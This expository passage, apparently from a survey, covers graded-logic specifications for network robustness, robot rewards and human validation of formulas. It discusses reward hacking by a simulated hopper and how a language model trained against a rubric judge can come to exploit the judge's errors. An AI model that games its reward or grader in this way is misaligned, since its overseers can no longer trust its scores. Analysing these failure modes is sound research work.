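Proofs take a lot of computation, so developers usually test a network by running the search for violations again on test pictures, which is called an attack. The result depends heavily on which loss guides the attack. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the attack found no violation, both when it was guided by the logic used in training and when it was guided by Quantitative Linear Logic.

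| Requirement and logic used in training | Survived own attack | Survived the other attack | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, digits: minimum | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Highest score, digits: DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Highest score, digits: Quantitative Linear Logic | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Exactly one of each pair: Quantitative Linear Logic | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 5.9 |

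The network trained with the minimum performs very well under its own attack but fails almost completely under the other. Its training used the same kind of search as its own attack, so the network may have learned to defeat that search without becoming robust.

With Quantitative Linear Logic, the attack gave a better estimate of the network's reliability, but still overestimated it. On the dice photographs, the attack found violations for about half, while Marabou found them for 79.4 per cent. A developer who relied on the attack would have thought the network more than three times as reliable as the proofs could show.

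### What a low loss means

The DL2 paper proved that the loss is 0 if and only if the network satisfies the specification, a property called adequacy. Capucci and colleagues object that in practice the loss is never exactly 0. If training lowers the loss from 10 to 0.01, the theorem implies only that the network violated the specification before and still does. It gives no reason to think the network is now closer to satisfying the specification, even though that is the purpose of lowering the loss.

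Capucci and colleagues therefore give every value of the loss a logical meaning. In their version of Quantitative Linear Logic, each proof has a number that measures how valid it is. The calculation starts from the numbers attached to the proof's axioms and combines them as the rules of the proof prescribe. The provability of a formula is the highest value that any proof of it can reach. If the axioms record a network's outputs, their adequacy theorem states that

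provability of the specification = e^(−loss)

The boot picture's loss of −0.42 corresponds to a provability of 1.52, and the altered picture's loss of 0.34 corresponds to 0.71. A loss of 0 corresponds to 1. Every reduction in the loss now counts as logical progress, even if the specification is still violated.

This is more than a change of scale, even though the axioms contain the same numbers as the loss. A formula can have many proofs, and a roundabout one might conceivably score higher than the direct calculation. The logic's soundness rules that out. The completeness half of the argument then constructs, piece by piece, a proof that reaches the calculated value, so the highest proof score and the calculated value must agree.

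The theorem covers propositional specifications, which join statements about given outputs with "and", "or", "not" and "if". It doesn't cover "for every picture within ε", the part that makes robustness hard to achieve. Training still depends on the search for that part, and if the search misses the worst picture, the loss is too low. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that a version of the logic with quantifiers is needed to cover this part. The theorem gives the meaning of the loss that training produces, but doesn't guarantee that this loss will be low.

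### Formulas as rewards for robots

A robot usually learns to move by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the reward. The designer can base the reward on a temporal formula, for example by giving the robot the formula's robustness value at the end of each run. A robot that has never reached the nurses' station then gets a higher reward for stopping 3 metres away than for stopping 12 metres away, whereas a yes-or-no verdict would count both runs as failures.

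Under the usual minimum, though, Run A scores higher on "always at least half a metre" only if it leaves more room at the third reading. Replacing the minimum with the soft "and" at p = 1 gives the third reading 41 per cent of the weight and each of the others between 14 and 25 per cent. At p = 5, the third reading gets 90 per cent.

Temporal rewards also depend on the past. You can't tell from the robot's current position whether it kept its distance *until* it reached the station, so a method that predicts rewards from the current state needs a record of what has happened so far. El Mabsout and colleagues criticize the standard reward for a simulated moon lander because it, too, depends on earlier states.

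Fulfillment Priority Logic avoids temporal operators. At every step, the robot gets a separate degree for each objective. It learns to predict the long-run average of each degree, with later steps counting for less, and the formula then combines these averages. If the formula uses the geometric mean, a robot that alternates between full speed with no comfort and full comfort with no speed gets about 0.5, whereas it would get 0 if the degrees were combined at each step. Averaging first is sensible for a hopping robot, whose limbs have to slow down during part of each hop, but much less so for the hospital robot when it brushes past a patient.

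El Mabsout and colleagues tested the method on several simulated robots, with ten random starts each. They compared it with DDPG, the learning algorithm they had extended, and with newer algorithms, the strongest of which was CrossQ. The table shows how many training steps each algorithm needed to reach a set reward.

| Task | Target reward | Fulfillment Priority Logic | CrossQ | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
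| Landing on the moon (LunarLander) | 200 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |
| Hopping forward on one leg (Hopper) | 2,000 | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |

They trained their own robots on the formulas but measured success by the tasks' original rewards, which makes the comparison harder to rig. However, they also changed the learning algorithm by adding a term that pulls the robot's predictions towards the results it has observed, so some of the advantage over DDPG may not come from the logic. In a stress test on Hopper, this term reduced the average prediction error from 0.627 to 0.146.

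### The hopper that stood still

To isolate the effect of the formula, El Mabsout and colleagues trained Hopper with and without it, using their own algorithm in both cases. After 48,000 steps, the average original reward was 2288.80 with the formula and 750.35 without it. The average fulfilment, the formula's own score, was 0.625 with the formula and 0.194 without it.

Many of the robots trained without the formula learned to stand still. The original reward gives 1 point per step for staying upright, adds the forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort, so a motionless robot earns about 1,000 points over a run of 1,000 steps. The formula gives the same behaviour a fulfilment of only 0.000038.

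The original reward ranks hopping above standing still, since a good hopper earns more than 2,000, and CrossQ reached that level with the original reward after more practice. So standing still, which El Mabsout and colleagues call reward hacking, looks more like a place where learning gets stuck than a behaviour the reward favours. The formula seems to have helped the robot get past it sooner.

It is hard to say how much of this result is due to the logic, because the formula also changed the robot's task. The original reward measures the forward speed of the robot as a whole. The formula instead requires every limb to move forward and drops the bonus for staying upright. A designer could have made both changes in an ordinary weighted sum.

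The choice of "and" probably matters too. Suppose a motionless robot gets 0 for speed and 1 for saving effort. The ordinary mean of these degrees is 0.5, a substantial reward for standing still, whereas the geometric mean is 0. The published ablation changes the objectives and the connective together, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. A fairer test would train one group of robots on the ordinary mean of the same degrees and another on the power mean.

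El Mabsout and colleagues report that, despite its faster start, their method performed worse than its rivals at the end of long training. One possible reason is that a degree of fulfilment can't exceed 1. Once the hopper is fast enough to count as fully fast, going faster doesn't raise that degree, although the original reward still increases with speed. If the designer only wanted that speed, going no faster is correct behaviour and the benchmark penalises it unfairly.

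### Graded training before an exact proof

The follow-up *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic* (Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues, 2026) used degrees to prepare a controller for a strict proof. The proof had to show that the controller always brings a system back to its resting state, for example a pendulum to its upright position. The standard evidence is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of remaining energy. It is 0 at rest, positive everywhere else, and falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step.

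Earlier work trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together by solving an exact optimisation problem in each round. The solver finds the state where the function falls least, and the program corrects the networks at that state. The rounds continue until no violation remains. Each round is slow, and a randomly initialised network needs many of them.

Abdelgawad and colleagues first train on sampled runs of up to 15 steps. One degree measures how much the function falls during a run, and another measures the task, such as getting the pendulum upright with little effort. The geometric mean combines the two. The exact loop starts only after this pre-training.

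| System | Exact loop only | With graded pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 33 min 56 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Wheeled robot following a path | 4 min 1 s | 15 s |

These averages over five trials amount to speed-ups of 18.85 and 16 times. The controllers also settled faster, with the pendulum coming to rest in 13.8 seconds on average instead of 60.6. The comparison of settling times is less fair, because only the new method trained its controllers for speed and low effort.

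Separating graded training from exact checking is attractive for safety. A badly drawn membership function can waste training time, but it can't produce a false certificate, because the exact loop checks the original condition and ignores the degrees. The certificate covers only stability, while low effort and quick settling were graded aims without a proof. The proof also applies to a neural-network model of the pendulum, and the controllers had just five to seven hidden units, so the method has not yet been shown to work for larger robots. Abdelgawad and colleagues tuned the curves by hand for each system.

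### Degrees that stop and margins that don't

A program that maximises a formula's score will exploit any gap between the formula and the intended behaviour. The shape of the grading scale affects which gaps raise the score.

The patient's comfort reaches degree 1 when the hospital robot is 1.5 metres away, so the robot gains nothing by staying further away, which usefully removes a reason to avoid the ward altogether. But the degree is 0 at every distance below half a metre. Training therefore gets no signal when the robot improves from passing at 0.3 metres to passing at 0.4, even though the patient needs that improvement.

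Abdelgawad and colleagues deal with this by leaving a slight slope at the bottom of the curve. A run in which the Lyapunov function rises or stays level scores at most 0.01, with smaller rises scoring slightly higher. A run that meets the target scores 0.9, and further progress can raise that to 1. The hospital's designer could likewise let the comfort score rise from 0 at contact to 0.01 at half a metre.

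Margins without an upper limit always provide a gradient, but they also reward excess. If distance from people were the robot's only requirement, the best policy would be to park in an empty storeroom. Other requirements can limit this, depending on how "and" is computed. With a soft "and" at p = 1, a requirement met by a margin of 5 gets only about half a per cent of the gradient when combined with one violated by 0.2. With a plain sum, both get the same weight, and the surplus can offset the violation.

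One formula in the image experiments requires the correct class to score above a fixed number. A network can meet this requirement by adding 100 to the score of every class, and the usual prediction loss, cross-entropy, doesn't penalise this loophole because it depends only on the differences between scores. Flinkow and colleagues note that the requirement doesn't prevent the label from changing. On the pictures of clothes, Marabou proved this requirement for 99.0 per cent of cases, but proved the requirement that the correct class keep the highest score for only 23.2 per cent. The two figures come from different networks, and neither shows that a network used the loophole. Still, someone who read "99 per cent verified robust" would probably think it meant that the correct class kept the highest score.

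### Training against a judge

The risk is greater when a learned model supplies the degrees. In rubric-based training, a language model writes several answers, a judge model scores each against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The judge's mistakes then become part of the reward.

A judge that wrongly gives full marks to 2 per cent of answers is excellent for measurement. But if the model being trained writes 16 independent answers to each question, the chance that at least one wrongly gets full marks is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28 per cent. Training then reinforces whatever got that answer full marks, so such answers become more common and the error rate rises above 2 per cent.

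Agreement figures for judges are therefore a weaker guide to training than to evaluation. Even with the 89 per cent agreement with human annotators reported in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, a model could receive the wrong reward on roughly one criterion in ten. If a judge keeps its verdict when the criterion is reversed, as Bagaria and colleagues often observed, the reward hardly depends on whether the answer does what the designer asked, and training will reinforce whatever else raises the score.

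Rubric training can still produce real improvements. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model learned to write research plans while a frozen copy of the original model graded them against rubrics drawn from published papers. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70 per cent of the research goals. This is better evidence than a rise in the grader's scores, because the experts had no part in the reward. However, they judged only how good the plans looked and did not have to carry out the research.

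The image network withstood the attack used in its training but not the other one. This suggests that a developer who trains a model on a rubric scored by one judge should measure the result with a different judge, and have people read a sample of the answers that the first judge scored highest.

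## Whether people can tell what a formula says

An engineer can prove that the robot meets its formula, but somebody still has to confirm that the formula expresses what the ward staff want. Researchers often assume that people can do this by reading the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or something similar. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran an experiment.

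### Reading formulas

The 62 participants came mostly from the general public, and 13 rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Every participant saw 30 STL formulas, each paired with a starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The formula limited the routes a robot could take, and the participant had to decide whether every permitted route would win the game. Participants could answer that the formula was valid, that it permitted a losing route, or that it permitted no route at all.

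On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would get about 33 per cent, but half of the formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could have expected 50 per cent. Participants also leaned towards "valid", and were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning route. In a safety check, wrongly judging a formula valid is the more dangerous mistake, because the reader approves a formula that allows harm.

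The formulas came in three formats: raw symbols, indented English, and a decision tree. Participants liked the English best but did not score significantly better with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28), and participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

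*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better when they have to draw example routes before answering. Its 55 participants took a tutorial with practice questions and then judged ten formulas each in a similar game with only two answers, valid or invalid. One group just answered. Another had to draw three winning routes that the formula permitted before answering "valid", or one permitted losing route before answering "invalid". A third group did the same with software that rejected any route the formula did not permit.

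| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62 ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes | 66 ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes with feedback | 67 ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but participants still misjudged about one formula in three, which makes inspection a weak safeguard. The differences between the groups were not significant. After Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up, each group had only 13 to 15 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also lasted a single session, and longer training might work better.

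A weakness in the exercise may explain the result, since three winning routes don't show that no losing route exists. When a formula was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it, so they had understood the constraints but missed the danger. One participant used the better method of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for ways it could get caught.

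Both experiments used pass-or-fail formulas, so they give no direct evidence about graded ones. But validating a graded formula with a required degree involves the same task plus some arithmetic, so people are unlikely to find it easier. Suppose the equal-weight mean of promptness and comfort must reach 0.5. To validate this, a nurse would have to notice that it permits a five-minute delivery that passes half a metre from a patient, where comfort is 0. One advantage of a graded formula is that it ranks runs. The staff can rank the same runs without reading the formula, and the engineer can compare the two rankings.

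### Driving rules against drivers' judgements

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, made this comparison for self-driving cars. They simulated 92 traffic situations, with several ways of driving through each, and showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of videos of the same situation. The drivers chose the more reasonable driving in each pair, making 40,560 choices across 1,682 pairs. Experts who had not seen these data wrote a rulebook with 14 rules about matters such as collisions, clearance, lanes and speed.

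The rulebook's ranking matched the crowd's overall preference on 78.9 per cent of the pairs it could rank, slightly below the median driver's 84.1 per cent. The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because two rules had no order between them.

Disagreement among people explains only part of the remaining error. Helou and colleagues added a small decision tree to settle the unranked pairs. This combination was still wrong on 13 per cent of the pairs where more than nine in ten drivers made the same choice, and such pairs account for about a quarter of all its errors.

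Some of the failures came from badly chosen numbers. In one pair, the rulebook preferred a car that changed lanes to stay further from pedestrians on the pavement, but all 14 drivers who judged the pair preferred the car that stayed in its lane. The required clearance was too large. In another, 33 of 34 drivers preferred a slow car that passed close to a pedestrian in the road over a much faster car that left more room. The rule allowed for speed, but not enough. Other failures came from missing rules, such as one requiring cars to give way at a pedestrian crossing.

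The strict order of priority also caused trouble. One car strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, while another came very close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook ranked the second car higher because staying on the correct side had higher priority, but all 14 drivers preferred the first.

*ScenicRules* tested a newer rulebook on the same videos and reached 80.9 per cent. Choosing a separate order of priorities for each traffic situation raised this to about 86 per cent, but the program picked each order to fit the same answers it was then scored on. In one case, several pedestrians walked up close to the car, and the rulebook favoured swerving to restore the distance. People mostly wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the closeness. A membership function for "comfortable distance" would have the same problem in a hospital, because it gives the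 same degree whether the robot approached the patient or the patient approached the robot.

### Fitting the formula to people's choices

A program can also use people's choices to replace a badly chosen number with a better one. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) starts from a temporal formula whose weights are unknown. A person picks one of two runs, and each choice becomes an inequality requiring the chosen run to have a higher weighted value than the other. The program then looks for weights that satisfy the inequalities.

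The hospital robot gives a simple version. Let w be the weight of comfort in a mean of comfort and promptness. If a nurse prefers Run B to Run A, then

0.6w + 0.5(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w)

which means that w is above 0.6. Further choices narrow the range.

The method searches only among weights that preserve the sign of the robustness value, so the fitted formula can't rank a run that breaks the traffic rules above one that obeys them, whatever the person's preferences. In a pilot study with a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, the method captured people's preferences about as well as existing methods and did notably better on safety.

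Nested formulas make the search for weights harder, because the weight of a part is multiplied by the weight of the clause that contains it. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) take logarithms to turn these products into sums, so that standard solvers can find the best weights. They applied this version, which also accepts rankings and demonstrations, to robot navigation and Formula 1 data.

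The safety guarantee matters because a model can match people's judgements on average and still make terrible choices. Helou and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, which in effect gives each rule a weight. It matched the crowd on 79.1 per cent of pairs, but in a case where the car had to hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, it ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. Their rulebook had about the same overall accuracy but could not produce that ranking.

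Choices between runs do not fully determine a formula either. The nurse's preference for Run B fits a mean with more than 60 per cent of the weight on comfort, but it also fits the unweighted minimum, or an equal-weight mean with a different curve for comfort. These three formulas will rank other runs differently. Choices also cannot determine the required degree, because squaring every score leaves the ranking unchanged but turns 0.7 into 0.49.

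More data don't necessarily help. In *ScenicRules*, one version of the clearance rules scored a car by its worst moment and another by the sum of all its violations. Switching between them changed only six preferences in the whole dataset, and accuracy stayed at about 81 per cent. Over a thousand comparisons therefore give little evidence of whether people care about the worst moment or the total, presumably because the two measures favour different options in only a few of the pairs.

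### From ordinary language to a formula

Language models can now write a first version of the formula. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) mentions their use for translating requirements into STL and warns that the output needs accurate human supervision because the models make errors. The experiments with the capture-the-flag formulas suggest that people may struggle to provide it.

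In *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 turn two sentences about a factory into structured goals. One goal was to run a batch that needs 92 per cent of peak load, and the other was to keep the load below 80 per cent. Ordinary software then detected the conflict. They tested a single scenario and left to future work the step where an operator confirms that the structured goal matches the sentence.

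Users could check a formula by reading a translation of it back into English. The indented English in the first experiment was a literal translation of this kind, and it didn't improve accuracy. A fluent paraphrase might be easier to follow. But if the model still has the original request in its prompt, it may paraphrase the request instead of the formula, and the user would then approve her own request without having checked the formula.

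Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in a collection of hundreds from real Java projects. An automatic test can also estimate how much a specification rules out by altering a correct output and checking whether the specification rejects the altered version. Lahiri reports that this test and a consistency check exposed five faulty specifications or labels that human labelling had missed. An engineer could do the same for the robot by taking a run that the staff liked, moving its path half a metre closer to a patient, and checking that the degree falls.

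Lahiri also describes TiCoder, a tool that asks the user about examples. A language model writes several candidate programs, and the tool looks for inputs on which they give different outputs. If the request is to find the elements shared by two lists, the tool might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. The study was small and did not involve temporal logic, but each question was about a single output, which is much easier to judge than a formula.

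For temporal formulas, Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people runs whose robustness value is barely positive. With a half-metre limit, such a run would pass a patient at 0.51 metres. A nurse who objects to it has found that the limit is too low. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates example runs so that the writer of a formula can notice a gap and revise the formula. Its developers found it useful for their own formulas, even though they knew the logic well.

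### A dialogue for the hospital robot

Suppose a nurse asks for deliveries that are "prompt and comfortable", and a language model returns two candidate formulas. One takes the minimum of the degrees of promptness and comfort, and the other takes their equal-weight mean. If one run is both faster and further from people than another, the mean ranks it higher and the minimum never ranks it lower, so asking the nurse to choose between them would reveal very little about which formula fits the request. The program should look for pairs of runs that the two formulas rank in opposite orders.

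| Pair | First run | Second run | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 min, 0.9 m (Run A) | 10 min, 1.1 m (Run B) | Second (0.4, 0.5) | First (0.60, 0.55) |
| 2 | 11 min, 1.3 m | 9 min, 1.0 m | Second (0.4, 0.5) | First (0.60, 0.55) |
| 3 | 5 min, 0.90 m | 10 min, 0.91 m | Second (0.40, 0.41) | First (0.70, 0.46) |

Pair 1 alone isn't enough, because a nurse who picks the second run might care more about comfort. Pair 2 reverses the roles, so its first run is slow and keeps a generous distance. If she picks the second run in pair 1 and the first in pair 2, her choices fit a weighted mean with more than 60 per cent of the weight on comfort. The opposite choices fit a mean with less than 40 per cent on comfort, and picking the first run both times fits a weight in between. No weighted mean of these degrees fits if she picks the second run both times, because comfort would need more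 than 60 per cent of the weight for pair 1 and less than 40 per cent for pair 2.

That seems to support the minimum, but pair 3 is a harder test. Under the minimum, one centimetre of extra distance outweighs five minutes of waiting. Hardly anyone would agree, and if the nurse picks the first run, the minimum is wrong too. The harmonic mean fits all three of her answers. The program must therefore be able to reject both candidates, which it can't do if it only asks her to choose between them.

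The answers to the first two pairs also depend on the curves. An equal-weight mean would predict the second run both times if promptness fell steeply between 10 and 11 minutes and comfort levelled off above a metre. The engineer can check for this by repeating the questions at other times and distances.

Another pair of runs, each 7 minutes long, can show whether she judges comfort by the worst moment or over the whole run. In the first, the robot passes a patient at 0.8 metres for a second and otherwise stays at least 2 metres from everyone. In the second, it follows a patient at 0.9 metres all the way to the ward. The second run scores higher under "always comfortable" (0.4 against 0.3), but the first scores much higher under an average over time.

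How the program presents the runs also matters. Helou and colleagues warn that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation, and a short clip can't convey a five-minute wait. The program could state the times in writing, and people could judge the distances next to the real robot. Patients should answer the questions about distance, since they are the ones who have to be comfortable.

No pair chosen this way will reveal a requirement missing from every candidate formula. For example, both formulas give the top score to a fast delivery that keeps well away from everyone but brings the medicine to the wrong patient. A search for edge cases would miss this run too, because it is far from the boundary of either formula. Helou and colleagues recommend that people comment on each choice they make. The nurse should likewise be able to say what is wrong with a run that both formulas rate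 highly.

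## What degrees of truth leave out of human intent

A nurse's choices between runs can correct a bad curve, weight or connective. Some philosophers raise the more basic objection that no calculation with degrees can match what people mean by vague words. If they are right, a formula that fits every choice the nurse has made so far could still go wrong on the next one.

### The dozing patient

Suppose a patient is dozing, so "the patient is asleep" has degree 0.5. Its negation has degree 1 − 0.5, which is also 0.5. If "and" takes the minimum of the two degrees, "asleep and not asleep" has degree 0.5, and so does "asleep and asleep", although the first sounds contradictory and the second merely repeats itself. Taking the product instead gives 0.25 for both, and the Łukasiewicz "and" gives 0 for both. Any rule that uses only the degrees of the parts must give both sentences the same degree,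 because the parts have degrees 0.5 and 0.5 in each.

The philosophers Kit Fine and Hans Kamp both published arguments of this kind in 1975. Fine considered a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are both borderline, but "it is pink and red" is completely false, because the two colours exclude each other. He called such links between borderline statements penumbral connections. Kamp objected that a contradiction should not be true to any degree.

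In one of the published replies to Elkan's *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994), Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel give a starker example. John Doe's plane has crashed somewhere remote, and nobody knows whether he survived. If "John Doe is alive" has degree 0.5, then "John Doe is both dead and alive" is also half true.

This example fails because the 0.5 measures ignorance rather than partial truth. Dubois, Prade and Smets stress this distinction in their reply to Elkan. The dozing patient differs because even a perfect view of her would leave it unclear whether she counts as asleep.

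Her case can also lead to bad behaviour. Suppose the robot's message must be quiet if the patient is asleep and easy to hear if she is awake, and "asleep" and "awake" both have degree 0.5. A mumble at half volume is quiet and easy to hear, each to degree 0.5. Both rules then have degree 1 in all three standard logics, because each rule's second part is as true as its first. Silence and normal speech each fully satisfy one rule but satisfy the other to degree 0.5 at most. The mumble therefore satisfies the specification best, although it may wake the patient without telling her anything.

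Halfway actions are sometimes right, as when a dim light suits a dozing patient. When they are wrong, the engineer can add the missing connection as a requirement, for example that the robot must either stay silent or speak intelligibly. This is a good reply to Fine and Kamp for any connection the engineer has noticed, but the engineer can't tell from the degrees alone which connections are missing.

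### What people say about borderline cases

In experiments, many people accept statements such as "asleep and not asleep", which Kamp's objection assumes they reject. In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5 feet 4 to 6 feet 6. The students marked four statements about each man as true, false or "can't tell": that he was tall, not tall, both tall and not tall, and neither. Many accepted "tall and not tall" for a man of middling height. Ripley (2011) also found that people accept such sentences, which he calls borderline contradictions. Reviewing this research, Alxatib, Pagin and Sauerland (2012) conclude that many ordinary speakers are disposed to accept borderline contradictions.

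The minimum fits the general pattern. "Tall and not tall" has a degree near 0 for someone who is clearly tall or clearly short, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 for someone in the middle. But the answers to the simpler statements in the line-up experiment fit the usual "not" badly. The table gives the percentage of students who chose each answer.

| Height | "Tall" is true | "Tall" is false | "Not tall" is true | "Not tall" is false |
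|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet 4 | 1.3 | 98.7 | 94.7 | 3.9 |
| 5 feet 11 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 25.0 | 67.1 |
| 6 feet 6 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

If an engineer used the share of students who accepted "tall" as a degree of truth, the man of 5 feet 11 would be tall to degree 0.46 and "not tall" should have degree 0.54, but only 25 per cent of students accepted "not tall". The shares who called "tall" false and "not tall" false add up to 111.8 per cent, so at least nine of the 76 students must have rejected both. No connective that computes "not tall" as 1 minus "tall" can reproduce these answers.

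The experiments don't settle what people mean by a borderline contradiction. Someone who accepts "tall and not tall" may mean that the man is tall by one standard and not by another. Alxatib and Pelletier explain their results partly by how people use such sentences in conversation, and Ripley argues that existing theories of vagueness need extra assumptions to predict his results. A nurse who says that a patient is "asleep and not asleep" probably means that the patient is dozing, not that the robot should treat the patient both ways at once.

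### Elkan's theorem

Elkan also attacked fuzzy logic with a theorem, which he had first presented in a conference paper in 1993. It makes four assumptions. "And" is the minimum, "or" is the maximum, "not" is 1 − x, and logically equivalent statements have the same degree. Elkan then takes two ways of writing "if A then B" that are equivalent in Boolean logic:

- not (A and not B)
- B, or (not A and not B)

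Let a and b be the degrees of A and B. The first formula has degree max(1 − a, b), and the second has degree max(b, min(1 − a, 1 − b)). If a < b < 0.5, the first degree is 1 − a and the second is 1 − b. These differ, so the fourth assumption rules out this case. Elkan repeats the argument with A and B swapped or negated until only b = a and b = 1 − a remain, so the degrees of any two statements, even unrelated ones, must be equal or sum to 1.

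If A is completely false, the first formula has degree 1 and the second has degree max(b, 1 − b). The two must be equal, so b must be 0 or 1. Under these assumptions, if a language has even one completely false statement, none of its statements can be partly true.

The problem appears in the robot's Run B, where no alarm sounded and the delivery was prompt to degree 0.5. Suppose the rule is that if an alarm sounded, the delivery was prompt. The first way of writing this rule gives Run B a degree of 1, and the second gives it 0.5.

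Dubois, Prade and Smets reply that no serious work on fuzzy logic has ever made the fourth assumption. When A is completely false, the second formula amounts to "B or not B", which fuzzy logicians don't expect to be fully true. Many other equivalences still hold. For example, "A and (B or C)" always has the same degree as "(A and B) or (A and C)". Bělohlávek and Klir later gave simpler proofs in *On Elkan's theorems* (2007) to clarify what the theorem means.

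The reply succeeds, and Elkan called the fourth assumption the most controversial. But he thought the surviving equivalences allow only limited reasoning. Dropping only the law that every statement is either true or false doesn't avoid the theorem, because the degrees still collapse under the equivalences of intuitionistic logic, which rejects that law. In practice, a tool that simplifies a specification's formulas by Boolean rules before computing their degrees could halve Run B's score on the alarm rule.

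Elkan also had a practical complaint. He searched the abstracts of more than 1.3 million papers and found no report of a working expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. The successes were controllers, usually with fewer than 100 rules, in which no rule used another rule's conclusion. He credited their success to their small size and careful tuning. Dubois, Prade and Smets answered with a list of larger systems, including one for medical diagnosis. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, rejects Elkan's division between controllers and expert systems, but holds that fuzzy logicians still need to give a positive argument for their way of modelling vagueness. A train that brakes smoothly under fuzzy control isn't such an argument, since its engineers could tune the numbers until it braked smoothly.

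### Why 0.62 and not 0.63?

The word "comfortable" is vague, but its curve assigns 1.12 metres a degree of exactly 0.62. In *Fuzzy Logic and Supervaluationism*, Bradley (2007) considers a statement like "cold to a degree of 0.734" as foreign to human thinking as a strict yes or no. He adds that a fuzzy system can't be more exact than the data its curves are based on.

The curve also has sharp boundaries. On the curve, being near the robot is completely comfortable at 1.5 metres and slightly less than completely comfortable at 1.49 metres. Nobody could say exactly where that boundary lies, just as nobody could for the one between comfortable and uncomfortable. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, because the borderline cases seem to have their own borderline cases.

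The philosopher Dorothy Edgington treats the exact numbers as an idealisation that can show how reasoning with vague words works, even if nobody could defend 0.62 against 0.63. Nicholas Smith goes further and argues that there is no single correct assignment of degrees, because the way people use a word leaves many assignments equally acceptable.

An engineer can apply Smith's reply by checking a range of curves. Suppose the comfort line may start anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 metres and reach 1 anywhere from 1.4 to 1.6 metres, while the promptness line stays fixed.

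| | Comfort | Equal-weight mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Run B | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.5 |

Run A has the higher mean with every curve in the range. Run B has the higher minimum with every curve except the most lenient, where the two runs tie. The ranking therefore hardly depends on the exact curve, though it still depends on the connective. Whether a run meets a required degree is more sensitive to the curve. If the manager demands a mean of 0.6, Run A passes with some curves and fails with others, so it should be reported as borderline.

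Precision may matter little when most cases are clear. In another reply to Elkan, the computer scientist B. Chandrasekaran recalls an experiment with Mycin, an early medical diagnosis program that gave each rule a numerical certainty. Two researchers replaced these numbers with much coarser ones, and the program solved the same cases just as well. It had enough medical knowledge to support the right conclusions strongly, so small differences in certainty didn't affect them. The numbers measured certainty rather than degrees of truth, but a specifier can run the same test on degrees of truth by rounding each one to the nearest 0.1 and seeing which verdicts change.

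### True on every acceptable reading

Fine and Kamp developed an alternative called supervaluation. It considers every acceptable way of making a vague word precise, each with its own sharp cut-off. A statement is true if it holds under every cut-off, false if it fails under every cut-off, and otherwise neither. Alxatib and Pelletier illustrate this with cut-offs of 177, 180 and 182 centimetres for "tall". The statement that someone is tall is then true at a height of 185 centimetres, false at 170, and neither at 179.

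This solves the problem of the dozing patient. She is asleep under some sharpenings and awake under others, but no sharpening makes her both. "Asleep and not asleep" is therefore false, while "asleep" and "asleep and asleep" are neither true nor false. Supervaluation also handles Fine's pink and red blob, because it doesn't compute the verdict on a compound from the verdicts on its parts. It fits the line-up experiment less well, because many students said that a man was both tall and not tall, which is false under every sharpening.

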